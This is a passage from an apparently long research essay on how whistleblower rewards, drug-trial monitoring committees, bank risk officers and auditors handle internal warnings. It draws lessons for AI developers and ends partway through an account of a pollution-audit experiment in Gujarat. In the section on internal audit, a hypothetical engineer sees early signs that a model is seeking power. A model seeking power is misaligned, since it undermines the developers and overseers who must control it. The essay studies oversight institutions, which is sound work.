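Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) studied companies whose employees had filed Sarbanes-Oxley complaints with OSHA. After the complaints, these companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, compared with similar companies, and the change lasted at least two years. Employees lost nearly all such complaints, so awards against the companies probably don't explain the improvement.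 A complaint may have prompted directors and auditors to look more closely at the accounts.

The improvement could also have happened without the complaints. Employees are more likely to complain when a company is at its worst, and a company at its worst often improves anyway. Comparing the company with similar ones helps only if they were in equally bad shape.

*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, avoids part of this problem by studying the law rather than individual complaints. Some states already had laws rewarding people who reported fraud against the state, and these could apply to companies in which state pension funds had invested. Dodd-Frank changed little for those companies, so they served as a comparison group. At companies newly exposed to rewards, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22% relative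 to that group.

This is stronger evidence than Wilde's because companies don't choose when Congress passes a law. But companies in which state pension funds invest may differ from the rest, and 2010 was an unusual time, soon after a financial crisis and amid many other new rules. Changes in detection are a smaller worry. Rewards should expose more hidden fraud, which would make fraud appear to rise, so a measured fall is if anything more convincing.

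Larger rewards also seem to bring in useful reports. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared False Claims Act lawsuits filed under stronger and weaker financial incentives. When incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, the Justice Department investigated for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those two shares should have fallen.

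Money can also encourage whistleblowing by making dismissal less frightening. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more complaints about workplace safety when unemployment benefits rose. The benefits were unrelated to whistleblowing, and the employees stood to gain no reward, so fear of losing their income had evidently kept some of them quiet. The result is relevant to AI developers, where a dismissed employee may lose unvested shares worth many times a year's unemployment benefit.

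None of the four studies follows a warning through a company to see whether a manager acted on it. Berger and Lee, like Wilde, show a broader and less direct effect: companies misreport less when their employees might blow the whistle. A finance chief may not make a false entry if they expect an employee to report it.

### Whether rewards weaken internal reporting

When the SEC was writing its whistleblower rules, companies objected that rewards would ruin their internal hotlines. They argued that an employee who could earn millions from the SEC would have no reason to tell a compliance officer for nothing. The company would then lose the chance to fix the problem early, and the employee might wait for the fraud to grow, since larger penalties mean larger awards. Companies wanted the SEC to require employees to report internally first.

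The SEC (2011) refused in its final rules to require employees to report internally first, but it gave them reasons to do so. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days keeps the date of the internal report, so a colleague who goes to the SEC in the meantime doesn't count as earlier. If the company investigates and passes its results to the SEC, the employee can receive credit for them. Taking part in an internal reporting system can raise the award percentage, and interfering with one can lower it. An unreasonable delay in reporting also lowers it, and the SEC reduced eight awards for that reason in 2025.

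According to the SEC's report for the 2017 financial year, about 62% of the people who had received awards by then were current or former insiders of the company they reported. Almost 83% of those insiders had raised their concern internally before going to the SEC, or had understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. So about half of all recipients were insiders whose company had a chance to act first. The SEC's latest annual reports no longer include the number of recipients who first reported internally.

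The SEC's figure is strong evidence against the idea that rewards generally make insiders bypass the company, but it has two weaknesses. It counts people who told a supervisor together with those who only believed a supervisor already knew. It also covers only people who won an award, and the rules favour those who reported internally. The share may be lower among the thousands whose tips did not lead to an award.

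In NAVEX's data, the median number of internal reports rose from around 1.2 per 100 employees in the early 2010s to 1.57 in 2024. If rewards had drawn employees away from company hotlines, it should have fallen after 2011. Personnel matters make up so much of the total that a fall in accounting complaints might not show. A large shift away from hotlines is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

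The Supreme Court's decision in Digital Realty has probably given employees a stronger reason to report to the SEC early than the awards have. Under the 120-day rule, employees can tell the company first without losing their claim to an award. But since Digital Realty, Dodd-Frank does not protect them from retaliation until they also report to the SEC. A company that wants to learn of problems first would gain more from a law that gave internal reports the same protection as reports to the SEC than from one that abolished the awards.

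## Safety warnings inside drug companies

Two kinds of rule affect what happens to a warning inside a drug company. The False Claims Act rewards insiders who report fraud, as the SEC does. Manufacturing and clinical trial rules apply earlier and give someone outside the sales department a say in whether a batch leaves the factory or a trial continues.

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act forbids companies from obtaining government money through false claims. American public health programmes pay for many prescriptions, so a drug company can break this law by misreporting its prices or paying doctors to prescribe its products. An employee with evidence can sue the company on the government's behalf, which is called a qui tam suit.

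The employee files a complaint that the court at first keeps secret, and the Justice Department investigates. If the department takes over the case and wins money, the employee receives 15 to 25% of it. An employee who continues without the department can receive up to 30%, but such suits rarely recover much. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each false claim. In 2010 the fine was between $5,500 and $11,000 per claim.

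Whistleblowers started 90% of the Justice Department's health fraud cases in the decade to 2005, according to KFF Health News. In a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Almashat and colleagues found that whistleblower suits accounted for 9% of drug companies' payouts to the government in 1991–2000 and 67% in 2001–2010.

### What the suits cost the people who brought them

*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) is based on interviews with whistleblowers from 17 fraud cases against drug companies, settled between January 2001 and March 2009. Of the 42 whistleblowers identified, 26 agreed to talk. Twenty-two of the 26 had worked for the company they sued, nine of them as executives or middle managers.

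Eighteen of the 22 insiders first tried to fix the problem internally. Twelve said their companies dismissed their complaints and told them to do as instructed, and four said their companies assured them the conduct was legal. One insider went to the head of the department, then to an executive vice president, and finally to the chief executive, the chief medical officer and the president, but still ended up in court.

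Eighteen of the 22 insiders also said their companies pressured them after they complained. Five lost their jobs, and five said the company kept them from finding work elsewhere. Others had their sales territory changed or were offered promotions or money to keep quiet. At least eight described ruinous financial losses. The court's secrecy did not always protect them, because an employee who had already complained internally was an obvious suspect. The cases took 4.9 years on average, and only two of the insiders still worked in the drug industry afterwards.

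All 26 received money, from $100,000 to $42 million after legal fees and taxes, with a median of $3 million. Most still thought the amount was small for the time and damage involved, although 22 said what they did had been important for ethical or similar reasons.

*New England Journal of Medicine strays* (2010), a post by defence lawyers on the Drug and Device Law Blog, criticised the study as a summary of conversations with 26 people. The complaint is partly fair, since the figures rest on the whistleblowers' own accounts. The sample also covers only successful suits, so it can't show how often drug companies ignore their staff. The study probably understates the personal hardship, because people whose suits failed had the same troubles but received no payment.

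Every whistleblower in the study denied being motivated by money. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) doubted this, citing Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million from settlements in a single month. But Ven-a-Care was an outside business that sued several drug makers, so its case is weak evidence about employees' motives. Only six of the 26 whistleblowers had set out to use the False Claims Act, which is stronger evidence. The others came to it through lawyers they had consulted about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because friends and family encouraged them. The prospect of a share of the money may still have mattered to the lawyers.

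The law has a bigger weakness for safety warnings, which is that it measures harm by how much money the government lost. TAP settled for $875 million in a case about inflated prices for its drug Lupron. Cell Therapeutics settled for $11 million in a case that included suppressing data about a dangerous side effect of its drug Trisenox. Only four of the 17 cases in the researchers' list mention false or missing safety information. An employee who knew of a rare but deadly side effect in a cheap drug might get the smallest reward for the most important information.

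### Ranbaxy's board and Dinesh Thakur

Ranbaxy was India's largest maker of generic drugs, and Dinesh Thakur managed its research information. In August 2004 his superior, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to check whether the company's claims to regulators around the world matched its data, according to The Quint, which draws on a book about the case.

According to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), Kumar presented 24 slides to the scientific committee of Ranbaxy's board on 14 October. The board's chairman attended, as did Brian Tempest, the chief executive, and Malvinder Singh, then president of pharmaceuticals. The company secretary had to leave the room. Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013) reports that Kumar told the committee the company had deceived regulators with false data on over 200 products sold in more than 40 countries. According to the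 book, somebody later destroyed the minutes.

Singh disputes much of this. He told Business Standard that Kumar had prepared no report and that a board meeting in Thailand, which Thakur described in court papers, never took place. Another long-serving director said he knew of no presentation by Kumar. The evidence that data were falsified is much stronger than the evidence that the meeting happened. Ranbaxy's own later audit found 122 wrong test results in its reports on how well its drugs kept, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, told the company that the false information was material to its review.

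Thakur resigned in 2005. He wrote to regulators and the World Health Organization but received no response. He then went to the FDA's commissioner, and an FDA investigator contacted him. He filed a suit under the False Claims Act in 2007. The FDA issued an import alert about Ranbaxy's products in 2008, but RAPS's *Ranbaxy pleads guilty to felony charges* reports that the company largely escaped its effects until 2012. Ranbaxy then accepted a court order to have an outside expert review its factories and to withdraw applications based on false data. In May 2013 it pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million. Fortune's *Dirty medicine* (2013) reports that Thakur's share was more than $48 million and that prosecutors charged no executives.

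If the published accounts of the meeting are right, the finding took about eight weeks to reach the board and more than seven years to produce an enforceable order, so lack of access to directors was not the obstacle. The executives whose sales depended on the false data attended the meeting, and Kumar could inform those present but had no power to stop a shipment. A meeting with the independent directors alone might have gone better, though even they would have had to choose between protecting the company's main business and being honest. Reporting outside the company did not guarantee action either, since the first regulators Thakur wrote to did not respond.

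### The Qualified Person and the monitoring committee

In the European Union, a drug maker may not sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. The Qualified Person, who must have a scientific degree and practical experience specified by law, is usually an employee or contractor of the manufacturer. They check the records to confirm that the factory made and tested the batch as the law and the drug's licence require, then sign a register that inspectors can examine. The batch stays in quarantine until they sign. Authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties, so the Qualified Person has a personal reason to resist pressure from the manufacturer.

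A Qualified Person can stop a batch, but only on narrow grounds. The licence defines what a good batch is, and a Qualified Person has no power to withhold a correctly made batch on the grounds that the approved drug may be dangerous. The check also relies on the factory's records, so a bad batch could get through if someone falsifies the test results well enough, as Ranbaxy's staff did to deceive regulators.

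A Qualified Person can't settle whether a drug in a clinical trial harms people. In many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the new drug, because that knowledge could affect the results. An independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and a statistician, looks at the results for each group while the trial is running, and is often the only committee that can see them. It advises the sponsor, normally the drug company, whether to continue, change or stop the trial. CTTI (2025), an American initiative on trial methods, distinguishes external committees from internal ones whose members work within the sponsor's organisation.

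| | Qualified Person | Independent data monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Production and test records for each batch | Trial results by treatment group |
| Whom they answer to | The manufacturer and the national regulator | The trial's sponsor |
| What they can do | Refuse to certify a batch | Recommend stopping or changing a trial |
| What binds the company | It may not sell an uncertified batch | Usually no formal duty to obey |

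Strictly speaking, the monitoring committee therefore has no authority to stop a trial. Some trials make its advice harder to ignore. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC* describes a cancer trial in which the steering committee makes the final decision but must tell the ethics committee whenever it departs from the monitoring committee's advice. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule without giving anyone a veto.

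### How often sponsors follow the advice

Committee members in an American survey and focus groups said that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations, but most recommendations are probably to continue the trial, which sponsors can easily accept. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* reviewed 586 published trials whose investigators had examined results early. Of these, 444 continued as planned, 53 stopped early because the treatment worked, and 22 stopped early because of harm. If committees had recommended stopping for harm in only those 22 trials and sponsors had refused every time, sponsors would still have followed the advice in 96% of trials. A high overall acceptance rate therefore doesn't show how often sponsors accept unwelcome advice, and neither the survey nor the review gives that rate separately.

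Indirect evidence suggests that monitoring committees make a difference. Among children's trials that ended early, 15.7% of those with a committee stopped because of the trial's own data, compared with 7.3% of those without one, according to *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*. Most of the others stopped for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of volunteers. But trials with committees tend to be larger, and larger trials are more likely to produce a clear result with or without a committee.

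Sponsors keep considerable power over trials. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* examined documents from 42 trials and found that the sponsor could stop 23 of them for any reason. The committees vary in quality. *Survey shows DSMBs' structure, operations* describes a survey in which only 55% of members said that their latest committee had rules on conflicts of interest, and 15% had received training or served an apprenticeship beforehand.

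### Vioxx and the first heart signal

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, but the FDA refused to allow that claim without a trial comparing the drugs directly, as FDA official Janet Woodcock explained in PBS's *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock*. Merck's trial, VIGOR, gave Vioxx to about 4,000 patients and naproxen, an older painkiller, to a similar number.

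When the monitoring committee first met, in October 1999, Vioxx looked like a success because patients taking it had fewer ulcers and less bleeding. A month later the committee learned that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. According to *Timeline* (2007), a chronology by the broadcaster NPR, the committee's minutes read, "while the trends are disconcerting, the numbers of events are small." The committee voted to continue the study.

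The numbers were large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If both drugs had been equally safe and the groups equally large, a split at least as uneven as 79 to 41 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. Looking at the data several times makes a false alarm more likely, but hardly enough to explain this split. The committee made a better argument in a later written statement, which Health Care Renewal (2006) quotes. It said it could not tell whether Vioxx was damaging hearts, naproxen was protecting them, or both. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results could not separate these explanations.

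Under either explanation, patients in the trial had more heart trouble on Vioxx than on naproxen. They also had fewer stomach bleeds, which can be fatal, so the decision to continue the trial in November 1999 was defensible. But the committee could have been better equipped to make it. In a letter responding to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, wrote that the committee's members were outside rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, which he considered appropriate for a stomach study. He listed no cardiologist. The chairman and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the post, and a Merck employee took the minutes. The chairman said he had always used his independent medical judgement.

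VIGOR ended in March 2000, and Merck gave the results to the FDA that June. Heart attacks had affected 0.5% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen preventing heart attacks. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five, far more than aspirin does. The exact ratio was uncertain because there were few heart attacks, but Merck's claim still needed strong independent evidence. The trial expert Curt Furberg pointed out that evidence of such an effect was lacking. The warning did not reach the drug's label until April 2002. Meanwhile, Merck marketed Vioxx aggressively, according to a statement at a 2004 Senate Finance Committee hearing.

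### The internal memo and the trial without a committee

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. These trials compared it with a placebo, which does not protect the heart. In an internal memo dated 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician combined the deaths from two of the trials and counted 34 among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. Adjusted for age and sex, the risk of death was about three times as high on Vioxx. Psaty and Kronmal found the memo among documents from lawsuits and described it in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (2008).

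Merck's report to the FDA that July gave 29 deaths against 17. It differed from the memo mainly in which deaths it counted. The memo counted deaths among everyone assigned to each group, including people who had stopped taking their tablets. The report mostly left out deaths that happened well after a patient stopped. Leaving them out can be reasonable, because a death long after the last tablet may have nothing to do with the drug, but it can also hide harm if people stop because the drug is making them ill. A regulator needs both counts to judge, and Merck did not send the FDA the fuller analysis until 2003.

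The FDA noticed the extra deaths anyway. In December 2001 it asked whether the safety monitoring board knew about them and had considered the ethics of continuing the larger Alzheimer's trial, which was still running. Merck replied that the trial had no such board. It had not informed the ethics boards at the trial sites either, because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It described the differences as "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The trial ran for about two more years, during which another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died.

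Psaty and Kronmal believe that a monitoring committee would have stopped the trial early. They can't prove it, and Kronmal had worked for a lawyer suing Merck. In VIGOR, a committee saw alarming numbers and let the trial continue. But in the Alzheimer's trials a committee could not have blamed naproxen, and its members would not have had to accept Merck's view that there was nothing to discuss. Merck had the finding, but nobody independent of the company had the job of looking at it.

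### The trial that ended Vioxx

In 2004 Merck was comparing Vioxx, which brought in $2.5 billion a year, with placebo in a trial on preventing colon polyps. After about 18 months of treatment, heart attacks and strokes became more common among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking placebo. *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006) recounts that the monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial and that Merck withdrew the drug from the market on 30 September.

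This committee had no more formal power than the one for VIGOR, but Merck did more than the committee recommended. The comparison with placebo had removed Merck's main alternative explanation, and continuing to sell a drug after its own trial had been stopped because of harm would have been hard to defend to regulators or in court. Advisers without a veto can be very influential when the evidence leaves little room for dispute, but in this case that evidence came after Vioxx had been on sale for more than five years.

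*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* reports over 80 million users and suggests that Vioxx could have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure applies the excess risk from the polyp trial to every user. Many people took the drug for far less time than the trial's patients, so the true number is probably much lower, though still large.

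Whether Merck's managers acted in bad faith remains disputed. Merck announced in 2006 that a 20-month investigation for its board had concluded that senior management acted with integrity. A securities lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* said that such a conclusion from the company's own counsel could not surprise anyone. Mayer noted that Merck had won more than two-thirds of the jury verdicts up to early 2007. But the case for independent monitoring doesn't require bad faith, because managers who sincerely believed in naproxen's protective effect would have made the same mistake.

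Stopping a trial can also cause problems. Nissen criticises the researchers who halted another trial of painkillers and Alzheimer's disease in late 2004, amid the alarm over this class of drugs. Their hasty response to one safety warning left data that nobody could interpret reliably, which made the next question harder to answer.

### Differences between drugs and AI models

A monitoring committee can count deaths and heart attacks, which everyone agrees are bad. Even so, the VIGOR committee and later critics disagreed about what 79 events in one group and 41 in the other meant. An AI developer has no comparable outcome to count before release. Its testers may find that a model gives better instructions for a dangerous experiment than last year's model did, and then have to argue about whether that would enable a real attack. A developer could reduce the argument by deciding in advance which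 test result would stop a launch, but people would still dispute the choice of test.

Drug companies also answer to a regulator that licenses each product. The FDA's refusal to accept an unproven claim led to the VIGOR trial, and the agency asked about the missing committee, which Merck had not raised. After the withdrawal, FDA officials recommended that two expert bodies review any proposal to sell Vioxx again. American AI developers need no such licence to release a model or bring back one they have withdrawn. If a drug company ignores an adviser, the adviser can expect a regulator to ask questions eventually, but the chief executive of an AI developer may have the final say.

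The other large difference is that AI models change faster than drugs. Vioxx was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so five years of evidence concerned one product. A developer may replace a model before an 18-month study of it could finish, and can change its behaviour sooner by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. A Qualified Person for AI would have to decide which changes count as a new batch. But a developer can repeat many tests within days and switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, whereas Merck had to retrieve tablets from pharmacies.

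AI developers also have no natural equivalent of blinding. During a well-run drug trial, the committee sees the comparative results but the sponsor's managers don't, so the managers can't explain away a bad result before anyone independent knows about it. At an AI developer, employees usually run the tests and their managers see the scores first. A developer could send the results to an outside reviewer at the same time as its managers, without a new law or a decision about who holds the veto.

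## Bank risk officers and access to the board

Ranbaxy's directors reportedly heard about the company's false data at a meeting that its top executives also attended. Banks are a better place to study whether taking a warning to the board helps. Many employ a chief risk officer, who tracks how much the bank could lose, and the person this officer reports to varies from bank to bank. A risk officer who reports to the chief executive depends on that person for pay and promotion, and the chief executive can soften a warning before the directors hear it. The financial crisis that began in 2007 revealed which banks had taken dangerous risks, so researchers could check whether the reporting line had made a difference.

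### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 American banks as they were organised in 2006. They could establish the risk officer's reporting line at only 85 of them, mostly larger ones. The officer reported directly to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had another arrangement or no risk officer.

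| Risk officer reports to | Banks | Stock return, July 2007 to December 2008 | Profit in 2007 and 2008, as a share of 2006 equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower | 16.6 points lower |

The table compares each group with the other 72 banks, after adjusting for size, capital, type of business and other features. The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its stock market value over those 18 months. The gap between the two groups is about twice that, at about 52 percentage points, which is probably too large for a reporting line alone to explain. The groups contain only seven and six banks, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the gap.

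Whether the risk officer was among the top executives made no measurable difference to a bank's stock return. Board risk committees were associated with worse returns unless they met often. By the study's estimates, a committee had to meet between six and seven times a year to offset the lower returns, and the average committee met about four times.

Directors are not always more cautious than managers. Banks with more independent directors, or more directors with a background in finance, did no better in the crisis, and did worse in some comparisons. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to earn more for shareholders. A risk officer could warn such a board directly and still fail to persuade it.

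### Stronger risk management and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at the risk officer's standing more broadly. They covered 72 listed companies that owned 78% of the assets in the American banking system, and built an index of risk management from six facts about each one:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
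- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They combined the six with a standard statistical method that gives the most weight to features that tend to occur together. They measured danger by the average fall in a bank's stock on its worst 5% of trading days, about twelve days a year.

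Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller losses on their worst days in 2007 and 2008. Worst-day losses were about 11% smaller at a bank that scored one standard deviation higher. High-scoring banks also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that difference faded once the researchers adjusted more carefully for bank size.

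From 1995 to 2010, the average bank's stock fell 4.7% on its worst days. A score one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with a fall of 4.1% to 4.4%, depending on the method. This modest benefit is much more believable than a gap of 52 points.

The six facts in the original index don't include whether the risk officer reported to the board. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in the *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”*, added that fact to a second version of the index, and the crisis results held. But it was only one of seven facts in that version, so the results can't show how much the reporting line contributed. When they split the original index, smaller worst-day losses during the crisis were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee, and higher profits with a well-paid risk officer.

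### Do cautious banks choose strong risk officers?

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk officer. The officer would then be a sign of the bank's caution and not the cause of its smaller losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this in their data. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had the most reason to strengthen their risk management, but it was weaker than other banks' in the following years, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

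To answer the objection, the two researchers compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference in culture between banks. They found that a bank's worst-day losses were still smaller after its index had risen. When they used the version of the index that included reporting to the board, the result was too uncertain to rule out chance.

Ellul and Yerramilli also used the tendency of banks of similar size to strengthen their risk management together between 1998 and 2000. Competitors' decisions are mostly unrelated to a bank's own caution, which may influence its own decisions. When they used only the part of a bank's index that its competitors' changes could predict, the results were similar. The test is clever but imperfect, because a 1999 law let banks enter new kinds of business, and banks of similar size may have changed their risks together too. Ellul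 and Yerramilli believe that strong risk management restrains banks and that changing attitudes to risk also matter, and they say the two are very hard to separate.

Aebi and colleagues have a weaker answer. They adjusted for how each bank's stock performed in the 1998 crisis, which should capture some of the bank's long-standing caution, and this did not change how much the reporting line mattered. They acknowledge that they could not rule out other hidden differences between the banks.

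### What happened when the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that did not, and found no evidence that either the committee or the officer changed how much risk a bank took.

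An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It mainly compared banks that had just appointed a risk officer with banks that already met the requirements in 2010, because the rest of the new law affected both groups. Risk fell after the law passed, but the banks with new risk officers did not improve more than the others. There was weak evidence that their risk rose. The paper also cites research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer. Their explanation is that people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances afterwards.

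These results are better evidence about cause and effect than the studies of the crisis, because the banks did not choose the change. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues recorded only whether a bank had a risk officer, and could not tell from its public documents whether that person actually reported to the committee. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give that person little influence.

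Later studies of boards have mixed findings. Stulz and Tompkins found that setting up a risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average. Many large and complex banks had one before the law required it. *Risk governance*, another study of American banks, found better performance and smaller extreme losses where boards had adopted risk appetite practices, which set out how much risk the bank is willing to take. This is again a correlation, but a risk officer has something definite to cite when the board has already agreed to a limit.

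The studies suggest that a powerful risk officer and an active board committee probably help a little, but that a law requiring banks to have the job title achieves little or nothing. The evidence on risk officers reporting to the board comes largely from seven banks.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, then Britain's largest mortgage lender. He warned that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. By his own account, he told the board that the bank should slow down, and the finance director kept this from being properly recorded in the minutes.

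James Crosby, the chief executive, dismissed Moore in November 2004. A former sales manager with no background in risk replaced him as group risk director. Moore sued as a whistleblower, and HBOS settled in 2005 on terms that kept him from speaking publicly. HBOS said that the dismissal was part of a reorganisation. It had hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's allegations, and KPMG did not support them. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it had a financial interest in keeping the client it was investigating.

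HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and had to be rescued. Moore first spoke publicly in evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, and Crosby resigned the next day from his new post as deputy chairman of the financial regulator.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that risk management had been a central weakness at HBOS. The group's risk staff had lower status than the divisions that made the loans. Successive risk directors lacked experience in risk management and knew that their next promotion would probably be to a job elsewhere in the bank. A 2015 report by regulators held the board and senior management responsible for the bank's failure and also criticised the regulator's supervision.

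Moore's work centred on how HBOS sold products to ordinary customers, while the bank's heaviest losses came from lending to companies, especially on commercial property. He is often described as the man who predicted the collapse, but that overstates his role a little, and keeping him might not have saved the bank. He was right about its growth and culture, and he did reach the board, but the chief executive could still remove him.

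### A director responsible for whistleblowers

The same parliamentary commission recommended that banks put protecting whistleblowers in the charge of a non-executive director, a board member who does not help run the company. British regulators adopted the idea in 2015 and required larger banks and insurers to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion" by March 2016. The remaining rules took effect that September.

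The champion oversees the firm's reporting system, including its independence, its effectiveness and how well it protects people from retaliation. The board must receive a report on the system at least once a year. The champion doesn't have to handle individual reports and has no power to stop a product or a loan. The rule gives one director a personal reason to ask what happened to the people who complained, and a regulator can hold that director to account.

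In June 2016, Barclays received anonymous letters that criticised a senior employee it had recently hired and raised questions about how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with the hiring. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written one of the letters. Colleagues told him that this was not appropriate, but he asked again in July, mistakenly believing he now had clearance. The security team tried to trace the author, with help from an American law enforcement agency, but failed.

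The board learned only in early 2017, when an employee raised the matter, that the bank's chief executive had tried to find a whistleblower. About half a year had passed by then, even though the bank already had a whistleblowers' champion.

In May 2018 the regulators fined Staley £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he had lacked integrity. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000. He remained chief executive until 2021, when he left over an unrelated matter. The fine showed that a chief executive could be penalised personally for such conduct, though employees may have given more weight to his keeping his job.

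### Internal audit at AI developers

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers copy another arrangement from banks, the internal audit team. Its members are employees who check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. They tell the directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports on how dangerous a model is.

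Without direct access to a risk officer, part-time directors depend on what the executives choose to tell them. That access matters more where a board can overrule a decision to launch, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

Suppose a developer tests a model for dangerous skills and its managers conclude that it is safe to release. Under Schuett's proposal, internal auditors could ask how the company chose its tests and whether it had left out a risk that other developers check for. They could sit in on the discussion of the results and challenge a convenient interpretation. They could also read documents and interview staff to find out whether the company was following its published safety policy or complying only on paper. They could hire outsiders to test its security by trying to break in.

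The internal audit team could also receive concerns from employees. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who don't answer to the research lead or the chief executive and could take the case to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer could show them technical details that would be dangerous to make public. Schuett notes that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

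He acknowledges the limits of internal audit. Audits annoy people and can delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so he wants outside auditors as well. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, and no standard method yet exists for auditing a frontier developer. Internal auditors also can't stop a launch themselves, and they would have helped at HBOS only if the directors had been willing to listen.

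When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have such a team, though he was relying on public information. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta do have internal auditors who report to a board committee, as large listed companies usually do, but those auditors may not check the tests of AI models.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopted part of the idea. Signatories agree to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company handles severe risks properly. An internal audit team "or equivalent" is supposed to support that person. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. The wording allows something much weaker than Schuett's design, such as a small group inside the safety team. Internal audit reports normally go only to the board, so outsiders can't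 easily tell which version a company has chosen.

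## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Internal auditors work for the company they check, so Schuett wants AI developers to hire outside auditors as well. An outside auditor doesn't depend on the chief executive for promotion. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, as HBOS did with KPMG, and can replace it with a more agreeable one the next year.

The best test of how much it matters that companies pay their own auditors is an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers randomly assigned factories to two audit systems, so they could measure the effect of the system itself. Most research on hotlines, whistleblower laws and risk officers, by contrast, compares companies that may have differed anyway.

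### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, there were safeguards: an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report.

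Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They moved 233 to a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one.

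| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
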